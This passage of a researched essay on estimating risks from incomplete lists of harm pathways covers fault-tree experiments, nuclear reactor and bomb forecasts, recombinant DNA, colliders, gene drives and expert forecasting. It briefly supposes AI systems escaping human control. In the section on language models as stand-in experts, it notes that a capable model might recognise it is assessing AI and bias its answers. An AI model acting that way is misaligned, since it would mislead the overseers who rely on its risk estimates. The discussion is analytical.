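Anyone who fills in the "other" row by judgement has to estimate how much the list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people can do this. They showed college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start and divided the delays among the branches.

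Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers told every group that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

Students who noticed that branches were missing should have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". The group that saw the full tree attributed 39% of delays to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. Students who did not see those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, using 13 mechanics who saw the full tree as the comparison group.

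| Group | People | Branches removed | "All other" should have received | "All other" received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues, who report these figures, describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics did a little better than that description suggests, giving "all other" about half the share it should have had, while students who saw the same tree gave it less than a third. But the samples were small, and even the mechanics missed more than half of the share that should have moved to "all other".

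In a second study, leaving out branches lowered the estimated total as well as distorting the shares. People who saw a shortened tree thought it less likely that a car would fail to start, whatever the cause. But in each group that saw a shortened tree, people's estimates put the three named branches in the same order as the estimates of people who saw the full tree.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may think of them but, unsure where they belong, file them under a branch that is on the page. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. They varied how credible the tree's origin seemed, had participants come up with causes, and looked at how participants sorted causes into categories. They found that the main problem was failing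 to think of the causes, that unclear categories made it worse, and that trust in the tree played no part. If they are right, warning experts that a list may be incomplete will do little good, just as the warning in the 1978 instructions did little. Making experts search for missing causes before they give a number seems more promising.

These experiments suggest that an expert who estimates how much a list leaves out will underestimate it. An expert's estimate would still be better than the zero that Murray and colleagues entered for their "leak" term, but in the car experiments the correct figure was two to three times the estimate. The students also already knew about the missing causes, an advantage that analysts of a new technology lack. The experiments do not measure how much professional analysts leave out, because any competent mechanic would have included the battery in the tree.

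### What reactor analysts missed

The first engineers to use fault trees on nuclear technology used the totals only to compare designs, because they had little data and knew that unforeseen mishaps were possible, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Reactor Safety Study went further and published frequencies for whole classes of disaster.

In July 1977, after letters from Congressman Udall, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed a group to review the study (NRC, 1979). In its report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group was "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much. It blamed a thin database, poor statistics and inconsistent handling of uncertainty from one step to the next. The group's chairman,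 Harold Lewis, said in a television interview that they had no reason to think the study had either overstated or understated the risk of an accident (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, *Nuclear Reactors*).

Others thought the study had overstated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and, at worst, too low by a factor of less than four. It agreed with the Lewis Committee that the error bars were too narrow, and put the factor at 13. An incomplete list of pathways can therefore still produce a total that is too high, if analysts overestimate the risk from the listed pathways by more than the missing ones would add.

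In March 1979, six months after the review, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Poor training and a badly designed control room led the operators to misdiagnose the reactor's problems repeatedly and take the wrong actions. Slovic and colleagues cite the accident as an example of experts failing to consider how human error can affect a technology. The Reactor Safety Study had included operators' mistakes, but giving a probability to a single mistake is different from foreseeing that people will act for hours on a mistaken understanding of the reactor.

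A list of pathways can also be incomplete because it omits a connection between parts. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. Suppose that each system fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all five fail together one time in ten billion. If a fire disables all five in just one emergency in a million, that is 10,000 times as likely as five independent failures. Analysts could have listed every pump and valve correctly and still have missed nearly all of the risk of losing all five systems if they overlooked how close the cables were.

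Slovic and colleagues add the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls, and the insecticide DDT, which came into wide use before scientists had considered its side effects. Because they chose cases in which experts had gone wrong, their examples show how analysts miss pathways but not how often. Measuring how often would require checking a large set of hazard analyses, including those of technologies that never failed, against what happened later.

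Counting core melts is a cruder test. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, so that rate implies fewer than one expected melt. There had been five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is rough, because the study examined two American designs and because a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. The count also doesn't show whether the analysts missed pathways or misjudged the probabilities of pathways they knew.

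Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, attributes the loss of cooling at Fukushima's Unit 1 to a failure to understand fully how its valves would behave once the plant was damaged. He wants analysts to model how several reactors on one site affect each other, how blocked roads and failed power lines would hinder a rescue, and how operators could recover from an accident already under way. He names incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis, nearly four decades after he and Kaplan responded to the critics.

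Garrick sees completeness largely as a matter of effort. He says analysts know how to do more complete assessments but do not do them because regulations do not require it. His view fits valves, roads and neighbouring reactors, which engineers could have studied in advance. It fits less well for a technology whose possible uses nobody has worked out, because more effort will lengthen the list without showing how much is still missing.

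### Estimating how often something new turns up

Analysts who have a record of past incidents can estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new type, without having to imagine that type. Suppose a database holds 200 incidents, sorted by type, and 30 of them are the only one of their type. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is then about 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea.

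The logic of the estimate is to take each incident out of the database in turn and ask whether it would have surprised someone who had seen the other 199. It would have done so only if no other incident was of the same type, which is true of 30 of the 200 incidents. The estimate therefore relies on how often something new has turned up, which the "other" row does not record.

The figure depends on how finely the analysts divide the types. Few incidents will be unique if they class all data theft together, but many will be if they distinguish theft by phishing from theft by a malicious software update. The estimate also covers the number of incidents, not the harm they do. New types that made up 15% of incidents could cause almost none of the damage or most of it.

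A changing technology undermines the method more seriously. The calculation assumes that the next incident will come from the same source as the previous 200. Suppose a company releases an AI model that can do alone what earlier models could do only with a skilled person's help. Some previously impossible types of incident become possible, but the estimate stays at 15% because the database has not changed. The estimate will rise only after the new incidents have happened, when the warning is less useful.

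Analysts can still learn something by tracking the share of incidents that are of a new type. If 10 of the first 100 incidents after the database was well established were of a new type, and 25 of the next 100 were, the list of types is falling behind. But those incidents would already have done harm, and a technology that nobody has used has no incidents to count.

### Searching from the system and from the outcome

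Even if nobody can measure the gap, analysts can search more methodically. Murray and colleagues began with kinds of attacker, target and attack. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) begin with the features of the AI system. They sort these into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (the things a system's surroundings let it do, such as running code or using the internet) and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors ask what harm each feature could cause, whether the system performs well or badly. They also look for harms that arise when features combine.

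Assessors trace pathways forward from each feature to the harms it could cause, and back from harms in each area of society to the features that would make them possible. Wisakanto and colleagues ask for broad bands of likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, because they think precise probabilities need a historical record that does not exist. Assessors write down the assumptions behind each band.

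Either direction of search could have found the pathway missed in the example of the invented hospital. An assessor who started from the AI model's ability to read and sort thousands of documents might have asked how criminals would use it, and thought of them picking out the most embarrassing records. An assessor who started from the payment might have asked what would make a hospital pay, and listed locked files, a threat to publish records and a threat to switch off equipment. Two searches that start from opposite ends are less likely to miss the same pathway than two that start from the same end.

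Even a complete set of features does not give assessors a complete set of pathways. With 20 entries in each of the four categories, choosing one from each gives 160,000 combinations, and assessors can examine only a sample. The categories may also be missing entries. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can guarantee safety, and they recommend a generous margin for unforeseeable hazards. They also give a reason to think that such hazards matter more for AI than for reactors. A pump fails in ways that follow from its construction, but an AI system can find new ways of reaching a goal, including ways its designers did not anticipate. The set of pathways can therefore grow after assessors have finished their list.

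Working backward is especially useful when there are few outcomes to consider. SB 53, the Californian law with the $1 billion line, also covers events that kill more than 50 people, and there are far fewer ways for 50 people to die together than ways to misuse a computer. An analyst can divide such an outcome into cases that cover every possibility. For example, deaths from an attack with a pathogen require that someone obtains the pathogen and that it reaches people. But the next division, into ways of obtaining it, is complete only if it includes "or in some other way". This residual category is now further down the tree, where it may be smaller and easier to judge. An analyst can remove it only if a physical or legal barrier closes off every other way.

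### Possibilities nobody has conceived

Philosophers say that a person is *unaware* of a possibility if they have never considered it. The person cannot give that possibility a probability of its own, since doing so would mean considering it. But they can give a probability to the statement "something I have not considered will happen", and they can have evidence for that statement.

Suppose a company's analysts listed the pathways to harm for each of its last ten AI models, and four of those models caused a serious incident by a pathway that was not on the list. Before the eleventh release, the analysts have reason to estimate the chance of another unlisted pathway at about 40%, and to expect damage similar to that of the four earlier incidents, even if they have no idea what the pathway would be. Ten cases are a weak record, and the eleventh model may differ from the others in a way that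 affects the risk, which is another form of the reference class problem. The record is still better evidence than a feeling that the list looks complete.

When people discover a pathway they had not listed, they also have to decide how to revise their existing estimates. A simple rule is to give the new pathway some probability and reduce the others in proportion, so that a pathway that was twice as likely as another remains so. This works if the discovery doesn't affect how likely the other pathways are relative to each other, but it often does. Suppose a hospital discovers that intruders have been copying its files unnoticed for years. It must add this pathway to its list, but it has also learned that intruders are harder to detect than it had believed, so it must raise its estimates for every pathway that depends on going undetected.

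### Lower bounds

The experts at the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe reached a similar view of current work on AI. Modellers can study only a small part of the possible scenarios, so many current methods may systematically understate the total risk and in effect produce lower bounds. Jackson and colleagues consider such estimates useful for finding the most important pathways or comparing safeguards, but less suited to setting thresholds or assuring safety, which require an upper bound or a worst case. They add that nobody has an objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established catalogues of attacks, and for AI systems that escape human control, modellers have no past cases from which to infer what a full list would contain.

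An incomplete model gives a lower bound on harm only if its estimates for the listed pathways are cautiously low, and those estimates can be too high. Murray and colleagues, for instance, assume that safeguards never stop an attacker, which overstates the harm wherever safeguards work.

A risk model built in that way can justify restricting an AI model even if its list of pathways is incomplete, but it cannot then show that the expected harm is tolerable. Suppose a government will tolerate $36 million a year of expected harm from ransom attacks on hospitals. If a cautious estimate for the listed pathways comes to $60 million, the AI model is over the limit, and any pathway the analysts missed would only put it further over. If the estimate comes to $20 million, the government does not know whether the AI model is under the limit, because the unlisted pathways might add more than $16 million.

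Kaplan and Garrick might object to declaring any technology safe. In their view no risk is acceptable in isolation, and people should choose the option with the best mix of costs, benefits and risks. This weakens the demand for an upper bound, since choosing between two options requires only a comparison. But when the choice is between releasing a new AI model and waiting, most of the model's unlisted harms would come from releasing it, so whoever compares the two still has to judge how large those harms might be.

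If people use a technology many times without harm, that record puts an upper bound on the total risk from all pathways, whether or not they are on the list. To be 95% confident that serious harm follows fewer than one use in a million, a regulator would need about three million harmless uses, and future uses would have to resemble past ones. A company could gather such a record by releasing an AI model to a few users first. The record would still provide little evidence about people who had been kept out of the trial, such as criminals, or about harms that take longer to appear than the trial lasts.

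## What was forecast for earlier technologies without precedent

A regulator deciding how far to trust forecasts about a technology with no track record can look at earlier technologies that also lacked one. Nobody has compiled statistics on them, but several cases are well documented. The useful questions about each are whether anyone identified the harm pathway beforehand, how likely people thought it was, what rule they adopted and what happened.

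### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The explosion would heat nitrogen nuclei until they fused, and each fusion would release more energy, which might spread the reaction through all the air. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. In a 1982 interview, quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the physicist Hans Bethe said he had not believed Teller's idea "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in his calculations.

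Teller later studied the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. They compared how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The calculated losses were still larger, although the margin narrowed as the temperature rose.

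This comparison did not produce a probability. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton, wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million, but the physicists' report contains no figure to compare with that limit. The report is dated August 1946, a year after the first test, so the physicists may have relied on a rougher argument when they went ahead with the test. At the end of the report, they left open the possibility of some more complicated way of burning and asked for further work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. According to Nautilus, the report stayed classified until 1973, so few outsiders could look for mistakes in it.

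The first explosion did not ignite the air, though James Conant, one of the project's leaders, thought for a moment that it had. In 1979 the physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that no bomb could start a spreading reaction in the Earth's air or oceans. Unlike most forecasters, the physicists did not have to list the ways the harm could start, because the energy comparison applied to any bomb that might heat the air.

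### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, nine years after the first nuclear test, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb design, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), but the actual yield was 15 megatons, according to the laboratory's *66 years ago*.

For decades the usual explanation was that the designers had overlooked what lithium-7, the more common of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would do. Fast neutrons can split lithium-7 and produce tritium, which fuses readily. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this account as a dramatic example of a model that was too narrow.

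Blaming lithium-7 was reasonable but probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, confirm that estimates of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Yet when Los Alamos simulated the test with modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how the bomb's materials behave, and think the real reason may never be fully understood. Their paper does not include the new calculations, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

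The yield was also less of a surprise than the story suggests. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013) describes a telegram of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave about 15 megatons as an upper limit, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The planners used the most probable yield to decide how to protect equipment and the maximum yield to decide how to protect people. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had aircraft keep a distance based on an even larger explosion. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the defence agency that published their history, so they had some reason to defend the planners, but the telegram was sent before the test.

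The harm to people came from fallout, a pathway the planners had identified. At the midnight briefing before the Castle Bravo test, they discussed the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and judged it safe. They relied partly on a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, after which scientists could account for only about 5% of the radioactive debris. The rest had apparently risen into the stratosphere. The forecasters did not treat this as proven, but they calculated that any debris from that height would take more than 12 hours to come down and would by then be too dispersed and too weakly radioactive to be dangerous. They therefore assumed that the harmful fallout from Castle Bravo would come from a column 15 miles wide.

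The forecasters added several safety margins. They allowed for 12 hours of significant fallout instead of 6, included finer particles, which doubled the area they treated as dangerous, and widened that area by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. But the fallout came from a cloud about 100 miles wide and included coarse particles that fell fast. It began to reach the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. The margins had allowed for errors in the model's inputs, but the worst error was in how the model represented the cloud.

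Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even if the yield had been as predicted. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes, compared with 75 miles for Castle Bravo. If they are right, correctly forecasting the yield would not have protected the islanders.

The task force's weather officer, Commander Elbert Pate, overestimated one risk and underestimated another. In 1953 he warned that large explosions might set off typhoons, but a study of the 1954 tests found no significant effect on the weather. He was also one of the strongest believers in the theory that the stratosphere would trap the debris, and he wanted to give less weight to the rule that high-level winds had to blow away from inhabited islands. His superiors kept the rule, but fallout still reached inhabited islands.

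The United States evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Fallout also contaminated the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of them died that September of liver disease, which the radiation may have aggravated. The boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the US Navy had drawn to keep foreign observers away rather than to protect health. The United States then enlarged the area tenfold, to 570,000 square miles. Public anger about the test contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

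### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They identified the main danger themselves. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped and spread. Berg postponed the experiment, and in 1974 he and other leading biologists publicly asked researchers to pause the kinds of work that worried them most.

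In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss the risks of experiments with recombinant DNA. They had no data to calculate the probability of an accident from, so they ranked experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched the precautions to the rank. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them. The participants wanted to postpone a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines along these lines, with four levels of laboratory containment.

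The ranking depended on judgement, but containment did not require the biologists to predict exactly what a new combination of genes would do. Whatever genes a bacterium carried, it had to leave the laboratory and survive before it could harm the public. Containment therefore also worked against pathways nobody had described, as monitoring did at the invented hospital.

Containment also gave researchers time to test the danger. In the late 1970s NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into bacteria, then exposed mice to the bacteria. They were far less infectious than the virus. From 1978 NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only light precautions. There was no epidemic of the kind people had feared.

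Slovic and colleagues recount that leaders of the field soon regretted publicising such remote risks. People at first praised the scientists for their sense of responsibility. Then the most frightening speculation drew the most publicity, and critics vilified the scientists whose restraint had started the debate. Slovic and colleagues explain the reaction by people's tendency to judge an event as likely if they can easily imagine it. Describing a remote pathway in public can therefore make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. But the secrecy around the bomb calculations would have made a mistake in them harder to find.

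### Particle colliders and the chance that the argument is wrong

Colliders are machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Around 2000, people began to worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, in the United States, and later about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. Critics and physicists discussed three pathways to disaster. A collision might create a black hole that consumed the Earth. It might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

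The physicists' main reply was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them, often with more energy than any collider can produce. But strange matter made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass through without reacting, whereas a collider might produce some that moved slowly. A 1999 analysis therefore considered strange matter made in deep space, which would slow down, end up in newly forming stars and make them explode. From the number of exploding stars observed, it concluded that the chance of disaster was below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

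Ord and colleagues point out that the 1999 analysis needed about 30 steps to reach this figure. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the risk that the analysis was supposed to establish. They argue that a safety calculation gives the probability of harm only on the condition that its argument is sound. The probability that people need is

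P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed),

where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is".

Suppose that a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand (10⁻³) chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, and puts that chance at one in a thousand too. Then

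P(harm) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. About 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a more precise figure in the report would hardly change it. Physicists have not published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Using that figure instead of one in a billion would lower the total by only about 0.1%.

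Ord and colleagues say that an argument can fail at three levels. The underlying theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The theory may be adequate but the model may leave out something important, as the Castle Bravo fallout model did. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

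Ord and colleagues estimate how often arguments are flawed from the rate at which journals retract papers. One statistical study of biomedical articles suggested that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws should be higher. But physicists checking a collider's safety case may be more careful than the average author of a medical paper, and Ord and colleagues accept that errors may be rarer in the hard sciences.

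The chance of harm if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. If the reader in the example had chosen one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would have been two in a billion. If the reader had chosen one in ten, it would have been one in ten thousand. These totals differ by a factor of 50,000, and nobody has the data to show which is closer to the truth. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to use for the LHC.

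A critic could add that finding a flaw in a safety argument is not evidence that the feared event will happen. For example, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety argument based on the Earth's survival. People can only observe a universe in which their planet has survived, so they would see a long history of safety even if such disasters were common. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated an upper limit on the risk of one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the old limit.

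Ord and colleagues reply that anyone who wants to use a very low value for the missing figure, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, has to argue for it. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. The probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. That limit is not absurdly low for an event with no known mechanism, and a physicist might think the real chance is far lower. The formula shows that how much reassurance we can take from a probability of one in a billion depends on how reliable the argument behind it is, but it does not establish that colliders are dangerous.

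Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning does not forbid trivial acts such as dropping a pencil. Although no argument can completely rule out that dropping it would end the world, they say that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also allow for error in their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

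Adding an independent second argument for safety reduces the chance of error more than refining the first. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did something similar in 2008 when they defended the safety of the LHC. They argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate at once. If the black holes did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that the Earth would have stopped without being destroyed. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. These arguments are not fully independent, since a deep mistake about gravity could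 affect all of them, but each covers some of the ways the others might fail.

CERN went ahead after physicists reviewed the dangers and found no significant risk. Ord and colleagues had wanted further analysis that also involved people from outside physics. Neither machine has caused a disaster. Like the reactor record, this can rule out only a high annual risk, and Tegmark and Bostrom's point that only survivors can observe such a record weakens even that conclusion.

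### Gene drives and mirror life

An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to more than half, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes that transmit malaria. Even a field trial that released only a few mosquitoes could affect several countries and might be impossible to reverse.

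Scientists have assessed gene drives by listing "pathways to harm". In 2021 a team led by John Connolly studied a possible release in West Africa of mosquitoes with a gene drive that makes females infertile. The team began with eight kinds of harm and worked out 46 pathways that could lead to them. Most involved an increase in disease among people or animals. For example, a different mosquito that is better at spreading some other disease might replace the one that disappears. The team looked for the critical steps in the pathways and proposed experiments, modelling or literature reviews to find out whether those steps could happen, rather than multiplying probabilities along each pathway. A single good experiment may be enough to dismiss a pathway if it shows that a required step is impossible.

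Several members of the team worked with the project developing the mosquitoes, so they knew the insects well but also had an interest in the outcome. In 2016 the US National Academies had concluded that there was not enough evidence to support releasing gene-drive organisms, and had recommended testing them in phases, first in the laboratory, then in confined trials, and only then in the open environment. Nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild by the end of 2025, so the list of 46 has not yet been tested.

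Mirror life is at an even earlier stage. Proteins and DNA could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things build each of them in only one form. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants, because immune defences recognise molecules by their shape and might not respond to mirror-image ones. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it either. The 38, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, thought that success was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence showed that mirror life would be safe.

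The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did not assign a probability to the disaster. Their case depended on how the pathway would work, how much harm it could do and how hard it would be to stop. In 2025, scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where research should stop, which is hard to decide because some mirror-image molecules may be useful as medicines. Biologists could test the danger of recombinant DNA with a mouse virus they already understood, but testing directly whether a mirror bacterium would spread requires making one. Researchers therefore have to rely on experiments with its separate parts.

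### What a few famous cases cannot show

These cases are famous because they were dramatic or because people argued about them, so their fame is a poor guide to how common such cases are. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers that ran more than three times as many articles about fatal accidents as about deaths from disease, though disease killed about 16 times as many people. Histories of technology probably have a similar bias. Few writers describe a suspected danger that somebody quickly checked and correctly dismissed, and a harm that nobody traced to its cause can't appear in any history.

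There are also too few cases to estimate how often such forecasts succeed. The atmosphere did not ignite, recombinant bacteria did not cause an epidemic, and the colliders did not destroy the Earth. Even if forecasts of safety were wrong six times out of ten, three in a row would be right about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). The record also could not include a failure that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to record it.

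A good outcome does not prove that a precaution was unnecessary, since there may have been no danger, the precaution may have worked, or people may have been lucky. The years without an epidemic from recombinant DNA do not show which explanation is right, because for much of that time researchers did the riskier experiments under containment. The tests in which researchers deliberately exposed mice to the bacteria are better evidence that the danger was small. The evidence that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere comes from later physics, not from the outcome of the first explosion.

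A good outcome does not show that the next step will be safe, either. The forecasters in 1954 were reassured by the debris that could not be accounted for after the 1952 test, so they underestimated the cloud that reached Rongelap.

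## Expert forecasts in place of a record

A few famous cases are not enough to calculate a failure rate, so anyone who wants a probability for an unprecedented harm usually has to ask experts. The cyber models described earlier rely on such judgements at many steps. The weight a judgement deserves depends partly on how the experts reached it and partly on whether anyone has compared similar judgements with what later happened.

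### Scoring a probability

Kaplan and Garrick use a basket of coupons to explain what it means to give a probability to an event that can happen only once, but this doesn't help anyone judge the forecast afterwards. If a forecaster gives an event 10% and it happens, she may have misjudged it, or it may have been the one time in ten. Other people can check her forecasts only as a group. If she is well calibrated, about a tenth of the events to which she gave 10% will happen, about half of those to which she gave 50%, and so on.

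The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90% to an event that happened scores 0.01, and one who gave it 60% scores 0.16. On average, forecasters get their best score by reporting what they believe.

The Brier score is much less useful for rare events. If the true chance of an event is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% scores, on average, only 0.000081 worse than one who says 0.1%. Saying 80% when the true chance is 50% worsens the average score by 0.09, over a thousand times as much. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record and still be wrong by a factor of ten about every rare event.

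### Collecting and combining estimates

Murray and colleagues collected estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Experts first estimate alone, so that the most senior or talkative cannot sway the others. Then they discuss their reasons, which may reveal that two of them read the question differently or that one knows of evidence the rest had missed. Each then gives a second estimate, and the organisers combine these. Murray and colleagues also gave the experts practice questions and had skilled forecasters challenge their reasoning during the discussion.

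Averaging experts' forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel out. If five experts make independent errors of about the same size, the typical error of their average is 45% of one expert's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, because they have read the same papers and trust the same theory, the figure is 92%. Adding more experts of the same kind would hardly reduce the error.

Murray and colleagues give every expert equal weight, whereas a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke weights experts by their performance on test questions. The questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers but the experts do not. In a simplified version, each expert answers ten test questions with ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the truth. An expert whose ranges were that reliable would capture the truth with four or fewer of them only about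 once in 7,000 tries, so an expert who manages only four gets almost no weight. Among experts who pass the test, those with narrower ranges get more weight.

Cooke's method works only if the test questions draw on the same knowledge as the real question. An analyst who studies AI can find plenty of test questions about benchmark scores but few about harm, and an expert who predicts scores well may know little about criminals.

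### Language models as stand-in experts

Murray and colleagues had a language model answer under five expert profiles, such as the leader of a team that simulates attacks on large companies, and averaged its answers. They then checked whether the estimates made sense. The estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task and changed in the right direction when the attacker or the defences became stronger. They also closely matched the estimates of one of two groups of human experts.

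None of these checks compares an estimate with what happened. The five profiles may also not provide five independent opinions, because one language model generates the answers for all of them, and a mistake in what it learned will probably appear in every answer. Another language model wrote the profiles, and a language model also helped rank the benchmark tasks by difficulty.

Jackson and colleagues call this problem epistemic circularity, because the language models estimating the risk are built in the same way as the systems they assess. If language models generally overrate or underrate what language models can do, asking more of them will not reveal the error. Jackson and colleagues add that a more capable model might recognise that it is helping to assess AI and bias its answers. Policymakers may also trust a language model's estimate less than an equally accurate one from a human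 expert.

Testing language models on questions whose answers later become known would reduce the circularity. Karger, Bastani and colleagues built ForecastBench to score automated forecasters on a standard set of questions about future events. According to Jackson and colleagues, such tests do not yet cover the technical questions that arise in risk modelling. A language model may forecast elections well but still be poor at estimating how much AI helps a criminal write malware.

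### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) estimated the chance of various disasters and explained their reasons. They earned money for accuracy and for persuading others.

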